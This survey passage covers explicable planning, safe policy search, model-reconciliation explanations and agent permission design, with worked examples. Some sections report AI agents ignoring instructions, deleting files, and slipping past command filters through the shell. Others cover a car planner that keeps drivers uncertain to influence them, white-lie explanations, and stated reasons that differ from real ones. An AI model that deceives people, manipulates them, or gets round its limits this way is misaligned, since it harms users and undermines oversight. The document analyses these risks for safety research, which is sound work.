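Suppose a self-driving car is behind a car that brakes suddenly, and a person thinks there is a 90% chance that the self-driving car will brake and a 10% chance that it will steer into another lane. If it always steers, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3. If it always brakes, the divergence is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. The divergence is 0 only if the car brakes 90% of the time and steers the other 10%, so matching the person's probabilities gives a slightly lower divergence than always taking the most likely action.

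Calculating D directly would require the person's beliefs about the dynamics, T_H, and the policy they expect, π_H. Gong and Zhang learn only a single combined quantity:

u(s, a) = log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s)

The surrogate reward u is learned from people's judgements of which behaviour they expected. People see two short clips of the agent and answer "which did you expect?" instead of "which is better?". The method assumes that they choose by the same logistic rule as in RLHF, with the sum of u over each clip in place of its return. The agent then trains on r_A + λu, plus two terms from log p_A. One favours varied actions, and the other favours parts of the environment where outcomes are hard to predict. An accurate u would cancel the second term wherever the person knows the true dynamics, but an inaccurate u could leave the agent a reason to seek out unpredictable places. Some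 inaccuracy is unavoidable when outcomes are random, because the formula for u depends on the next state s′, while the learned function receives only s and a.

The ramp's rating of −5 fitted both a dislike of ramps and a fear of slipping. The surrogate reward u avoids this difficulty because an agent that only has to behave as expected doesn't need to know which explanation is true. But since u doesn't distinguish between the explanations, we can't use it to identify which false belief someone should correct.

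Gong and Zhang tested the method on four simulated navigation tasks. In two of them, the agent could take an icy path or a sandy one, and the simulated person expected it to take the sandy one. The agent took the icy path when it was likely to get stuck in sand, and the sandy path when sand would only slow it down. The researchers had tuned λ by hand for each task, so these choices may not show good judgement by the agent. Their supplement shows that behaviour moves towards the person's expectation as λ rises, so a large enough λ would presumably have made the agent take the sandy path in both tasks.

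### Braking on sleet

For their user study, Gong and Zhang simulated a motorway on which the car in front slows down abruptly. They first asked 15 people recruited online how much various features of driving mattered to them, and built r_A from the answers. Keeping a distance from the car in front mattered most. Of the 14 participants who passed an attention check, 12 expected the brakes to slow the car effectively on a sleety day, although the simulated road was slippery and braking worked poorly.

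The participants then compared clips, and the researchers trained three agents. A new group used a scale of 1 to 10 to rate how each agent behaved on sleet, and 11 responses were valid.

| What the agent learned from | Behaviour | Average rating | Return in M_A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designers' reward only | Steers into another lane at once | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| People's comparisons only | Brakes and stays in lane | 5.9 | 9.6 |
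| Both (explicable policy search) | Brakes, then steers | 7.6 | 11.0 |

The agent that learned only from people's comparisons came dangerously close to the car in front. Explicable policy search kept most of the return and got the highest rating.

The ratings differed significantly overall (p = 0.037), but with 11 people it isn't clear that explicable policy search beat the second-placed agent. The statistical test also seems to have treated each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people. Gong and Zhang take the low rating for immediate steering as further evidence of a false belief about brakes, since steering scored best on people's stated priorities. But people may just dislike abrupt lane changes, and an overall rating can't distinguish between the two explanations.

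### The box and the cup

In the driving study, λ happened to give a reasonable compromise. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) describes a case where a similar weight can lead to a dangerous result. A robot handing someone a box can put it at A, close to the person but near a cup, or at B, further away. Knocking the cup over does no harm if it is empty, but if it is full, the spilled water could cause an electric shock. The person can't easily see whether the cup is full.

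Suppose A is worth 12 to the person and B is worth 10. If the cup is full, A has a 2% chance of causing a spill worth −310, so A's value in M_A is 12 − 0.02 × 310 = 5.8.

| Place | Value in M_H | Value in M_A, empty cup | Value in M_A, full cup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 12 | 5.8 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a robot maximises the value in M_A plus w times the value in M_H. When the cup is full, A scores 5.8 + 12w and the alternative scores 10 + 10w, so the robot chooses A once w is above 2.1. Designers who picked w = 3 while testing with empty cups would see nothing wrong. They also can't find one weight that suits every situation, because the threshold depends on the stakes. If a spill were ten times as bad, the threshold would be 30.

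Safe Explicable Planning replaces the weight with a limit. The agent maximises the return in M_H, subject to a bound on the return in M_A:

maximise V_H^π(s) subject to V_A^π(s) ≥ δ · V_A*(s) in every state s

V_H^π and V_A^π are the expected returns of policy π in M_H and M_A, and V_A* is the best possible return in M_A. Designers choose δ, which is above 0 and at most 1. The method measures explicability by the return in M_H, which assumes that people expect whatever would work best in their own model. It also requires M_H to be known.

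With a full cup, the best return in M_A is 10. If δ = 0.8, the robot needs a return of at least 8, which excludes A, so it puts the box at B. If δ = 0.5, it needs only 5, so A is allowed and the robot chooses it. With an empty cup, it chooses A under either bound. Kulkarni and colleagues' search also limited cost, but they set the limit high to find the most explicable plans.

### Searching for safe explicable policies

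The usual methods for problems with constraints don't work here because M_A and M_H can have different dynamics. For example, the linear programs in the previous section describe a policy by how often it visits each state, but the same policy can have different visit frequencies in the two models. Hanni and colleagues therefore search through the policies themselves. Even a 4 × 5 grid has 4¹⁶ policies, or about 4.3 billion, if the agent can choose among four actions in each of 16 states.

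1. Work out the best policy in M_A. For each state and action, calculate Q*(s, a), the return from taking that action once and behaving optimally afterwards.
2. Remove every action whose Q*(s, a) is below δ times the best value in that state. If even perfect behaviour afterwards can't make up for the action, no policy that takes it there can satisfy the bound.
3. Start from the best policy in M_A and change one action at a time to one that is no better in M_A. Abandon a branch as soon as its policy breaks the bound in any state, since further changes of this kind can't raise its return.
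4. Among the policies that satisfy the bound, keep those that no other one beats in M_H.

Step 2 never removes an acceptable policy, but it leaves some unacceptable ones, because small losses add up. If the best return is 100 and δ is 0.9, an action that loses 2 points survives the pruning, but a policy that takes such an action ten times ends up with 80.

Step 4 usually leaves several policies, because a policy may be more explicable than another from some states and less from others. Suppose policy P is worth 60 in M_H from one state and 70 from another, while Q is worth 65 and 68. Each is better from one state, so the search keeps both. It discards a policy worth 58 and 68 because P is worth more from both states. The remaining policies form the Pareto set, and Hanni and colleagues prove that the search finds all of it.

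They also offer a faster, greedy search. It starts from the same policy, switches to actions that are at least as good in M_H whenever the bound allows, and stops when no switch improves anything. They give a proof that the result is always in the Pareto set, but a small example shows that it isn't always. Suppose a task has two stages, and a policy's value is the sum of the values of its choices.

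| Choice | Value in M_A | Value in M_H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1, option a | 0 | −1 |
| Stage 1, option b | −5 | 0 |
| Stage 2, option c | 100 | 10 |
| Stage 2, option d | 90 | 20 |

With δ = 0.9, the return in M_A must be at least 90 from the start of either stage. The search begins with a and c. If it starts with stage 1, it switches from a to b, which raises the value in M_H from 9 to 10 and leaves a return of 95 in M_A. It then can't switch from c to d, because b and d return only 85 in M_A. The search stops with a value of 10 in M_H, although a and d would satisfy the bound and have a value of 19 in M_H. Starting with stage 2 would have found that policy, so it is worth running the greedy search several times in different orders.

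The greedy search is so fast that repeating it takes little time. On the 4 × 5 grid with δ = 0.9, the full search evaluated about 149,000 policies in 90 minutes and found three in the Pareto set, while the greedy search evaluated 19 in about a second. For larger problems, Hanni and colleagues group similar states and make the agent take the same action throughout each group. The guarantees then hold only if the agent should take the same action in every state in a group.

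### Simulated cliffs and a real vase

In the cliff simulations, an agent has to reach a goal along the edge of a cliff. The agent can slip off in M_H but not in M_A. The best policy in M_A follows the edge, while the person expects the agent to stay as far from it as possible. The safe explicable policies take a path in between.

A second simulation puts the agent in a cave with two gold coins and a monster that moves towards it. The best policy in M_A collects both coins but stays close to the monster. The person underestimates how reliably the agent moves, so they expect it to keep away from the monster and collect only one coin. With δ = 0.9, the agent collected both coins and stayed farther from the monster, but took a longer route. The Pareto set contained 197 policies, and the researchers chose the one with the greatest average distance from the monster.

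In both simulations, the person is too cautious, so behaving as they expect makes the agent slower without putting it in danger. The bound mainly limits how much performance the agent gives up. These tests therefore give little evidence that the bound stops an agent from following an unsafe expectation.

The experiment with a physical robot is closer to the box-and-cup case. A two-armed robot had to bring a napkin to someone at a table. The person expected it to put the napkin beside their plate, but a vase of water was in the way, and in M_A, reaching past the vase was certain to knock it over. The best policy in M_A left the napkin by the vase, further from the person. With δ = 0.85, the robot drove round to the person's side and put the napkin beside the plate. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first.

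Both versions met the person's expectation about where the napkin would end up. But in M_A, every attempt to move the vase had a 5% chance of tipping it over, so the looser bound allowed the robot to risk the accident it was supposed to avoid. A fallen vase scored −10 and a delivered napkin +10, so this risk lowered the average return by only about 1 point in 10.

### Negative returns and rare disasters

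The bound multiplies the best return by δ, which only makes sense if the best return is positive. In the first delivery example, the best return is −12. With δ = 0.8, the bound requires a return of at least −9.6, which no route can achieve. The same happens for any δ below 1. Because the bound applies in every state, a single state with a negative best return rules out every policy, even if the task as a whole has a positive return.

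Adding a constant to the returns makes them positive but changes what δ allows. Suppose the robot gets an extra 20 points for delivering the box to either place. This doesn't affect which place is better, but with a full cup A is now worth 25.8 and B is worth 30. With δ = 0.8 the robot needs 24, so A is allowed. An absolute limit avoids both problems:

V_A^π(s) ≥ V_A*(s) − ε

In the box example, any ε below 4.2 excludes A, whether or not the robot gets the extra 20 points.

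Neither version reliably prevents rare disasters. Suppose the full cup tips over only once in 1,000 handovers, and a spill reduces the return by 1,000. Then A's expected return in M_A is 12 − 1 = 11, which is higher than B's, so A satisfies the bound even with δ = 1. A robot that made 100 handovers a day would spill a cup about every ten days. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes unsafe behaviour earns low returns, and name worst-case limits as future work.

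### Separate limits for harm and performance

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, set a limit on harm that doesn't depend on the return. In simplified form, the agent maximises its explicability score subject to two conditions:

expected cost ≤ d

expected return in M_A ≥ b

The cost function counts harmful events, d is the most harm the designers will accept on average, and b is the lowest acceptable performance. If spilling a full cup has a cost of 1, placing the box at A has an expected cost of 0.02. A limit of d = 0.01 rules out A, however valuable a quick handover is. Negative returns are not a problem because b can be negative, as in the delivery example, where it is −14.

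The method combines explicable policy search with constrained policy optimisation, which changes the policy in small steps, each chosen to keep the estimated costs within their limits. This is meant to reduce the risk during training as well as afterwards, but the estimates can be wrong, so the agent may still exceed a limit for a while.

The researchers tested it on a real robot arm and on two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations for safe reinforcement learning. In these tasks, a small robot has to reach a goal or press a button without running into hazards. The agents learned explicable behaviour that met the safety requirements and kept performance at the level the designers wanted.

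These experiments give the agent a ready-made surrogate reward. They show that an agent can respect the limits while pursuing a given idea of what people expect, but they don't test how well it would learn that idea from real people. A mistake in the surrogate reward should mostly make the agent surprising rather than unsafe, because the limits on cost and performance don't depend on that reward. This is an advantage over a weighted sum, in which a strong enough false expectation can outweigh any danger.

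The cost limit still applies only to an average, so a 1% chance of an accident with cost 10 counts the same as a 10% chance of one with cost 1. Designers can avoid this by giving each serious kind of accident its own cost function, which is 1 for any run in which the accident happens and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of that accident. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses probability directly, by planning so that the robot and the people around it stay in a safe state with high probability, even though the robot doesn't know how the people will act.

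The limits can also conflict. With a full cup, a cost limit of 0.01 leaves only B, which is worth 10, so if the performance floor were 11, the search would find no acceptable policy. All of these methods also depend on M_A, so if a sensor reports a full cup as empty, the robot will place the box at A under any of them.

### Choosing the limits

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang suggest estimating δ from the task. In one of their cliff worlds, the best return is 94 and the longest safe detour earns 90, so they set δ to 90/94, or about 0.957. This allows every reasonable detour. But if the agent really could slip, the bound would also allow a direct route with about a 2% chance of falling. A fall scores −100, so the expected return on that route would be 0.98 × 94 − 0.02 × 100, which is just over 90. Designers who use separate limits can choose them more carefully.

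1. For each serious kind of accident, decide how many are acceptable over the whole period of use, then divide by the expected number of runs. One spill in 10,000 handovers gives a limit of 0.0001.
2. Work out the lowest accident probability that any policy can achieve. If it is above the limit, change the situation, for example by having someone move the cup.
3. Find the best return that is possible within the accident limits. Set the performance floor below it by the amount of time or money that avoiding a surprise is worth.
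4. Vary the limits and note where the agent's behaviour changes. In the box example, the only value of δ that matters is 0.58, where A becomes acceptable. Someone should look at the behaviour on both sides of each change, as the vase experiment shows.
5. Repeat the calculation with a less favourable M_A, such as one in which the cup tips over twice as often. If the agent then breaks a limit, tighten the limit or improve M_A.

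Test runs alone are rarely enough to confirm a very low accident probability. If no accident happens in n runs, the true probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Confirming this way that the probability is no higher than 0.0001 takes about 30,000 runs without an accident.

### False expectations that nobody corrects

An agent can stay within all its limits and still leave a person with a false belief. For example, a passenger whose car always brakes first on sleet has no reason to question their mistaken belief that braking works there. Kulkarni and colleagues mention the extreme case where an agent deceives people by reinforcing their wrong expectations.

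Safety limits can make the eventual surprise worse. If the cup is usually empty, the robot keeps putting the box at A, and the person becomes more and more certain that it always will. When the cup is full, the robot goes to B instead. The person therefore least expects the robot's behaviour when the danger is greatest, and may already be reaching across the table towards A.

Gong and Zhang assume that watching the agent doesn't easily change what people believe about the dynamics. They consider this reasonable for ingrained biases, but not when the person lacks information. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* drops the assumption and has the robot predict how the person's beliefs and expectations will change during the interaction. *Expectation-Aware Planning* also allows for what people learn by watching. Someone who sees a robot go through a door, for example, can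 infer that it was unlocked, so the robot doesn't have to tell them.

An agent can use such predictions to correct people's expectations as well as to meet them. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) proposes that a robot choose actions that make people's beliefs about it as accurate as possible. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) estimates what a learner believes about a robot's reward function and picks demonstrations that rule out the learner's mistakes. An agent can also explain itself, as the next section describes.

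An agent can also use the same predictions to influence people. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a self-driving car repeatedly negotiates lane changes with the same human driver. The planner gives the car an incentive to keep the driver unsure whether it will yield, so that the driver stays unassertive and gives way more often. The planner weighs this influence against the driver's trust.

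Whether an agent can acceptably behave as a person wrongly expects depends largely on what else the person will do because of the false belief. If a passenger wrongly thinks that sharp lane changes are dangerous, the car can avoid them and the passenger loses almost nothing. But someone who wrongly thinks that brakes work well on sleet may one day take over the driving, when the car's safety limits will not protect them.

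## Correcting the person's model by explanation

An explanation can remove a person's false belief about an agent, whereas conforming to the belief leaves it in place. But even a long explanation may not help if the agent's reasoning depends on facts the person lacks. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call such an explanation a soliloquy. They propose that the agent instead tell the person the facts about M_A that make the agent's plan the best one in M_H too, which they call model reconciliation.

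Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the best plan in M. An explanation E is a set of changes to M_H, each of which makes it agree with M_A on one more fact about the current state, the goal, or the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. The explanation is complete if

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

"Complete" has a narrow meaning here. A complete explanation shows that no other plan is better, but it can leave many false beliefs uncorrected.

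### The smallest explanation of the delivery

In the delivery example, the person expects the robot to take the corridor, but it sets off across the courtyard. Suppose the person also thinks its battery is full, when it is at 60%. M_H and M_A then differ in three facts. The robot can explain any subset of these facts, which gives 2³ = 8 possible explanations, including saying nothing.

| What the robot tells the person | Best route in the updated M_H | Complete? |
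| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Corridor (8 minutes) | No |
| The corridor is blocked | Lift (10) | No |
| The lift is out of service | Corridor (8) | No |
| The battery is at 60% | Corridor (8) | No |
| Corridor and battery | Lift (10) | No |
| Lift and battery | Corridor (8) | No |
| Corridor and lift | Courtyard (12) | Yes |
| All three facts | Courtyard (12) | Yes |

The smallest complete explanation has two facts and leaves out the battery. "The corridor is blocked" would answer "why aren't you taking the corridor?", but the person would still think the robot was wasting two minutes by not using the lift. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) uses "foil" for a rival plan that the person has in mind. A complete explanation must make the courtyard the best route in the updated M_H, so it deals with every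 foil at once.

If the courtyard were locked too, the robot would have no plan to explain, but it could still add the locked courtyard to the other two facts to explain why it can't deliver the parcel. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) uses model reconciliation in this way for tasks that have no solution.

To find the smallest complete explanation, a program starts from M_H and tries single changes, then pairs, and so on. It works out the best plan for each changed model and stops at the first model in which the agent's plan is as good as any other. It can save time by first trying changes that affect the agent's plan or the plan that currently looks best. For example, if the corridor currently looks best, no fact about the lift will change that.

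Every additional difference doubles the number of possible models. In tests on a standard block-stacking task, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. The explanations in that task needed only two or three of the ten facts, while those in a logistics task with five differences needed four or five. A faster approximate test cut the time for two of the logistics problems from about 100 seconds to 36, but it returned three facts where a complete explanation needed five.

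### Facts that the person learns later

A complete explanation can stop working when the person learns something else that is true. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot plans to tuck and then drive. A person who thinks it can drive straight away will find the tucking pointless. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is a complete explanation.

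Suppose they later find out that driving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking lowers it, so the plan now seems to be missing a step. The robot could have avoided this by telling them two different facts at the start: driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it. An explanation is monotonic if it stays complete no matter which of the remaining differences the person later learns about. The two-fact explanation of the delivery is already monotonic, because the only remaining difference is about the battery, and 60% is enough for every route.

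The search for the smallest monotonic explanation starts from M_A and puts the person's false beliefs back in. It looks for the largest set of false beliefs that the person could keep, or lose in any order, without the plan ever looking wrong. The robot has to explain the rest. The search took 5 to 18 minutes on block-stacking problems where finding the smallest complete explanation took about 2 minutes at most. The extra time seems worthwhile for a supervisor who will keep learning about the robot, but not for a visitor who sees it once.

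### Explaining routes in a damaged building

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations with people in a follow-up paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used a mock version of the rescue mission in which the commander's map was made before the disaster.

In the first experiment, participants played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants only had to show that each route was correct and optimal, and they mostly reported every difference between the maps. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible and mostly produced the smallest complete explanation. Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the route's cost with that of alternatives.

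In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a route and judged whether the route was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The robot gave one of three kinds of explanation, chosen at random: the smallest complete set of facts, all the differences, or only the differences that concerned actions in the plan. The last kind was incomplete for some maps.

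Participants who asked for an explanation mostly reached the right conclusion, even when the explanation showed only that the route was workable. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that they trusted the robot more.

However, after a complete explanation the right verdict was always "optimal", so anyone who believed the robot without checking would have done as well as someone who checked. The results for incomplete explanations are better evidence of understanding, because the right verdict varied between maps. All the explanations were true, so the experiment can't show whether the added trust would have protected people from a false one or made them easier to mislead. Some of the reported counts are also inconsistent. The paper lists 382 cases that required an explanation, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have judged only 324.

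About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even though the route was already the best one on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, since participants had been told they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route. But the requests also suggest that people can't always work out which plan is best, although the definition of a complete explanation assumes they can. When they can't, the robot may need to include the comparison in its explanation: "The courtyard takes 12 minutes, and the two faster routes are closed."

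### Choosing what to say without knowing M_H

The search needs M_H as an input, and an agent rarely has it. If the agent can list the models the person might have, it can look for one explanation that works for all of them. For example, a delivery robot that didn't know whether the person had read the notice about the lift would mention both the corridor and the lift, even though the person might already know about the lift.

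Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, do without a written M_H. They train a program to predict whether people will find a step of the agent's behaviour understandable after they have read certain messages. The agent then picks the set of messages m that minimises

cost(m) + α × Σ (1 − L(step, m))

where L is 1 if the program predicts that people will find the step understandable and 0 if not, the sum runs over all the steps, and α sets how much each puzzling step matters.

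To collect training data, the researchers showed people a warehouse robot that took a fragile box to an inspection station before delivering it. Participants saw eight runs, the first without any explanation and the rest with messages in random order, and marked the steps they found puzzling. Of the 45 people recruited, the researchers excluded the seven who found nothing puzzling in the first run, leaving 38. A decision tree, a simple program that classifies cases through a series of tests, predicted the answers with an average score of 0.935 on data held back from its training. This score is hard to judge because most steps may have puzzled nobody, in which case a program that always answered "understandable" would also score well.

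The program's most useful prediction was that one message, "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1", would be enough. The smallest complete explanation included a second fact, that this box was fragile, but people could infer that from the detour. The method assumes that new users have about the same background as the people in the training data. All participants had read the same introduction, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for a more varied group.

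People may also respond differently to explanations that are equally good in theory. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2020 survey cites a study in which users valued some explanations more than others of the same size. A search that only counts facts would not distinguish between them.

### Plans that need less explaining

So far the agent has chosen its plan first and explained it afterwards. It can also choose a somewhat worse plan because that plan needs less explanation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose the plan and explanation together to minimise

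(number of facts in E) + α × (C(π, M_A) − C*(M_A))

on condition that the plan works in M_A and is the best one in M_H + E. A small α means that talking is expensive compared with extra work, as it might be for a rover on Mars with a weak radio link.

In the demonstration, a rescue robot's best route uses passages that opened when walls collapsed, and the robot has to give three facts to explain it. It can instead clear some rubble, which is less efficient, but then it only has to explain that the commander's preferred path is blocked. The table gives averages for the routes in the experiment with 27 people. The robot minimises the score.

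| Route | Facts to explain | Cost in M_A | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α |
| Expected by the commander | 0 | 16 | 10.5α |

On these figures, the robot should take the expected route if α is below about 0.13, the compromise if α is between 0.13 and 0.5, and its own best route above that. The averages come from different sets of maps, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

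The compromise has two drawbacks. Participants asked for an explanation of it about as often as for the robot's best route, because both looked wrong on their map. The compromise therefore shortened the robot's explanation, but people were still surprised. It also has to look optimal after the explanation, although the robot has a better plan. A commander who hears only about the blocked path will think clearing rubble is the fastest way through, and may send a rescuer the same way, unaware of the open passages.

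*Expectation-Aware Planning* treats explanations as actions that the robot can include anywhere in its plan. The planner tracks both the real state and the person's beliefs, and allows a step only if it will work and the person believes it will. If they don't, the robot must first reveal the missing fact by telling them or through another action. Ordinary planning programs can solve the combined problem, and finding a valid plan is no harder in the worst case than in ordinary planning. This complexity result doesn't cover finding the best mix of talking and acting, and the method still assumes that the robot has an exact M_H.

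### When to explain and when to conform

Whether an explanation is worth giving depends partly on how often the gap will recur. Suppose a briefing about a robot's permanent limitations takes 10 minutes, and behaving as people expect adds 3 minutes to each of the robot's trips. By the end of the fourth trip, the briefing has saved more time than it took. This comparison assumes that a minute of the person's time is worth the same as a minute of the robot's, but a rescue commander's time may be worth far more.

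Explaining a temporary fact, such as a blocked corridor, helps only on trips made before the fact changes. Someone also has to tell the person when the corridor reopens, or the explanation will leave them wrongly believing it is still blocked.

The timing of an explanation also matters. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *A unifying framework for expectation-aware AI planning*, point out that a warehouse supervisor may have made arrangements that depend on the robot taking its usual route, so the supervisor needs to hear about a detour before the robot leaves. A passenger in a car that is about to brake on sleet has no time to listen, so the car should behave as expected within its safety limits and explain afterwards. If the expected plan is impossible or unsafe, the agent has to depart from it. If the person may act on their false belief, the agent should explain even when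 the expected plan is as good as its own.

### Convincing explanations that are false

A false explanation can be shorter than a true one. If the delivery robot said that the courtyard takes 7 minutes, that claim alone would make the courtyard the best route in M_H. Chakraborti and colleagues' search rules out false explanations because every change has to make M_H agree with M_A. The method with learned messages has no such rule, and Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that its messages don't have to be true. Designers who use it should let it choose only among messages they have checked.

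Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about such white lies. In their scenario, a member of a rescue team is taking a roundabout route because rubble blocks several paths. A truthful explanation would list every blocked path, but falsely claiming that one door is blocked would satisfy a teammate at once. Across the study's scenarios, people split into two camps, for and against misleading a teammate. About 60% approved of the lie when the teammate was a robot. If the teammate would find out later, approval disappeared unless that teammate was a robot.

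These opinions about an imaginary case don't show that such lies are harmless. A teammate who believes the door is blocked will use that belief in later decisions, and may keep an injured person waiting behind a door that isn't blocked.

A true explanation can mislead by leaving something out. The delivery robot didn't need to mention its battery to explain its plan, but a person who still thinks the battery is full may next send the robot on an errand it can't finish. A complete explanation covers only the plan it was made for, so the agent should check again for relevant errors in the person's model when the task changes.

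An agent can also sincerely give a false explanation because its own model, M_A, is wrong, like the robot that mistook a parked trolley for a wall. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states the usual assumption that the agent treats its own model as correct. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, instead propose a dialogue in which either side may be missing facts. When a person objects or does something unexpected, a language model identifies which side is missing which fact, and the robot either updates its own model or tells the person the missing fact.

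Their dialogue ends with the person restating what the robot has told them, because M_H + E describes the person's beliefs only if they took in the explanation. Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment to test the dialogue but report no results. Restating may be too weak a check, since someone can repeat a sentence without drawing any conclusion from it. A stricter check would be to ask the person for a prediction, such as which route the robot will take once the lift works again.

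### Explanations from language models

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair with a robot arm that lets the robot and its user correct each other's models. When a user asks, for example, why the arm can't grasp "the greenish cup", a language model checks whether the robot has such an object in its database, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot has located the cup in the room, and whether a precondition is missing. It reports the first mismatch it finds. If the user disagrees, for instance by saying that the microwave is open after all, the robot corrects its own model.

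The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It was right every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79% of the time when a precondition was missing. Its suggestions for fixing the problem were right 78% of the time. Many errors came from obscure names in the robot's data. For example, the kitchen cabinet was listed under an IKEA product name that the model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy on missing preconditions from 79% to 92%. The same language model did considerably worse without the robot's data, when it had only the camera image and some general background.

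The test had no users, and one of the researchers did the grading along with the same language model that wrote the explanations. Letting the user overwrite M_A is also risky, because the user may be mistaken. A robot that can easily check whether the microwave is open should do so before accepting the change.

Besch and colleagues' robot has an explicit list of objects, actions and preconditions. Other recent systems also combine a language model with a planner that has an explicit model. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to answer users' questions about plans, and *Mind the Prompt* (2026) adapts the wording to the user's estimated state of mind. In such systems, the planner supplies the facts, so someone can check the explanation against them.

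A coding agent usually has no such planner, and its explanation need not match what led to its action. Language models can also write explanations that fit what they are told but have nothing else to support them. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), 13 models had to invent explanations that would make two contradictory statements compatible, and an explanation could succeed without being true. The models had clear limitations at this task, and longer reasoning was associated with less success.

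An agent's explanation can combine a claim about the facts with a claim about why it acted. Suppose a coding agent says that it didn't reinstall a package because the package was already there. The user can check whether the package is there with one command, and if it is, they can correct their own model whatever the agent's reasons were. It is harder to establish that this fact was the agent's reason, which matters for predicting what the agent will do next time. Developers can test this by running the agent repeatedly on two copies of the project, one with the package and one without. If the agent skips the installation just as often in both, the reason it gave doesn't explain its behaviour.

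## Permissions and confirmation when the gap remains

Explanations take time, and agents often fail to identify which of a person's beliefs are wrong, so some will remain when an agent acts. The people who build and use agents can still limit the harm by choosing what an agent may access, which actions need approval, whether someone can undo an action, and whether software enforces a limit or the instructions merely state it.

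Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a Downloads folder. If the agent can open only that folder, it can't delete tax records that the user has forgotten are stored elsewhere. If deleted files go to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, a misunderstanding about which files to delete takes only a few minutes to fix. Both protections work even if nobody finds out what the user believes.

### Limits in software and limits in words

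*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the model didn't follow an instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and the instruction had dropped out of its context in 28, as apparently happened in the OpenClaw incident. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved some permanent loss.

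Software limits also failed, often because they controlled the wrong thing. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the command line, so the agent could still read a blocked file through the command line. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's text instead of its effect. Blocking "rm", for example, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. A rule attached to the file would cover both routes. Sandboxes confine an agent to part of a computer, but they also blocked some legitimate work, which pushed users to switch them off.

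Precise limits also take effort to write. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Some relied on the agent to comply, some had a second AI model check its actions, and some used ordinary code that always gives the same verdict for the same input. None fully combined formally defined rules, enforcement by ordinary code and little work for the user.

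### A rule for when to ask

Let p be the chance that the user would object to an action, L the loss if the agent takes it and they do object, and c the cost of interrupting them. The agent should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user still wants a file in the Downloads folder, and asking them takes half a minute.

| | Move to a recoverable bin | Delete permanently |
| --- | --- | --- |
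| Chance of objection (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss if they object (L) | 2 minutes to restore it | 300 minutes to recreate it |
| Expected loss (p × L) | 0.2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cost of asking (c) | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Decision | Go ahead | Ask |
| Ask if p is above | 25% | 0.17% |

The last row, c/L, shows why an agent shouldn't use one probability threshold for everything. An agent that asked only when p was above 20% would handle the bin correctly but would delete the file permanently without asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the point more generally.

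The rule is a special case of the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work in statistics and decision theory from 1956 and 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the general version to language-model agents:

net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − c

The agent asks the question with the highest net value and acts once no question has a positive one.

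An agent that doesn't ask can leave the file alone instead of deleting it, an option the simple rule ignores. If g is the benefit of a deletion the user wants, asking gains the smaller of p × L and (1 − p) × g. Suppose permanent deletion frees a little disk space worth 0.4 minutes to the user. Asking then gains at most 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 minutes, which is less than the time the question takes. The agent should move the file to the bin rather than ask or delete it permanently.

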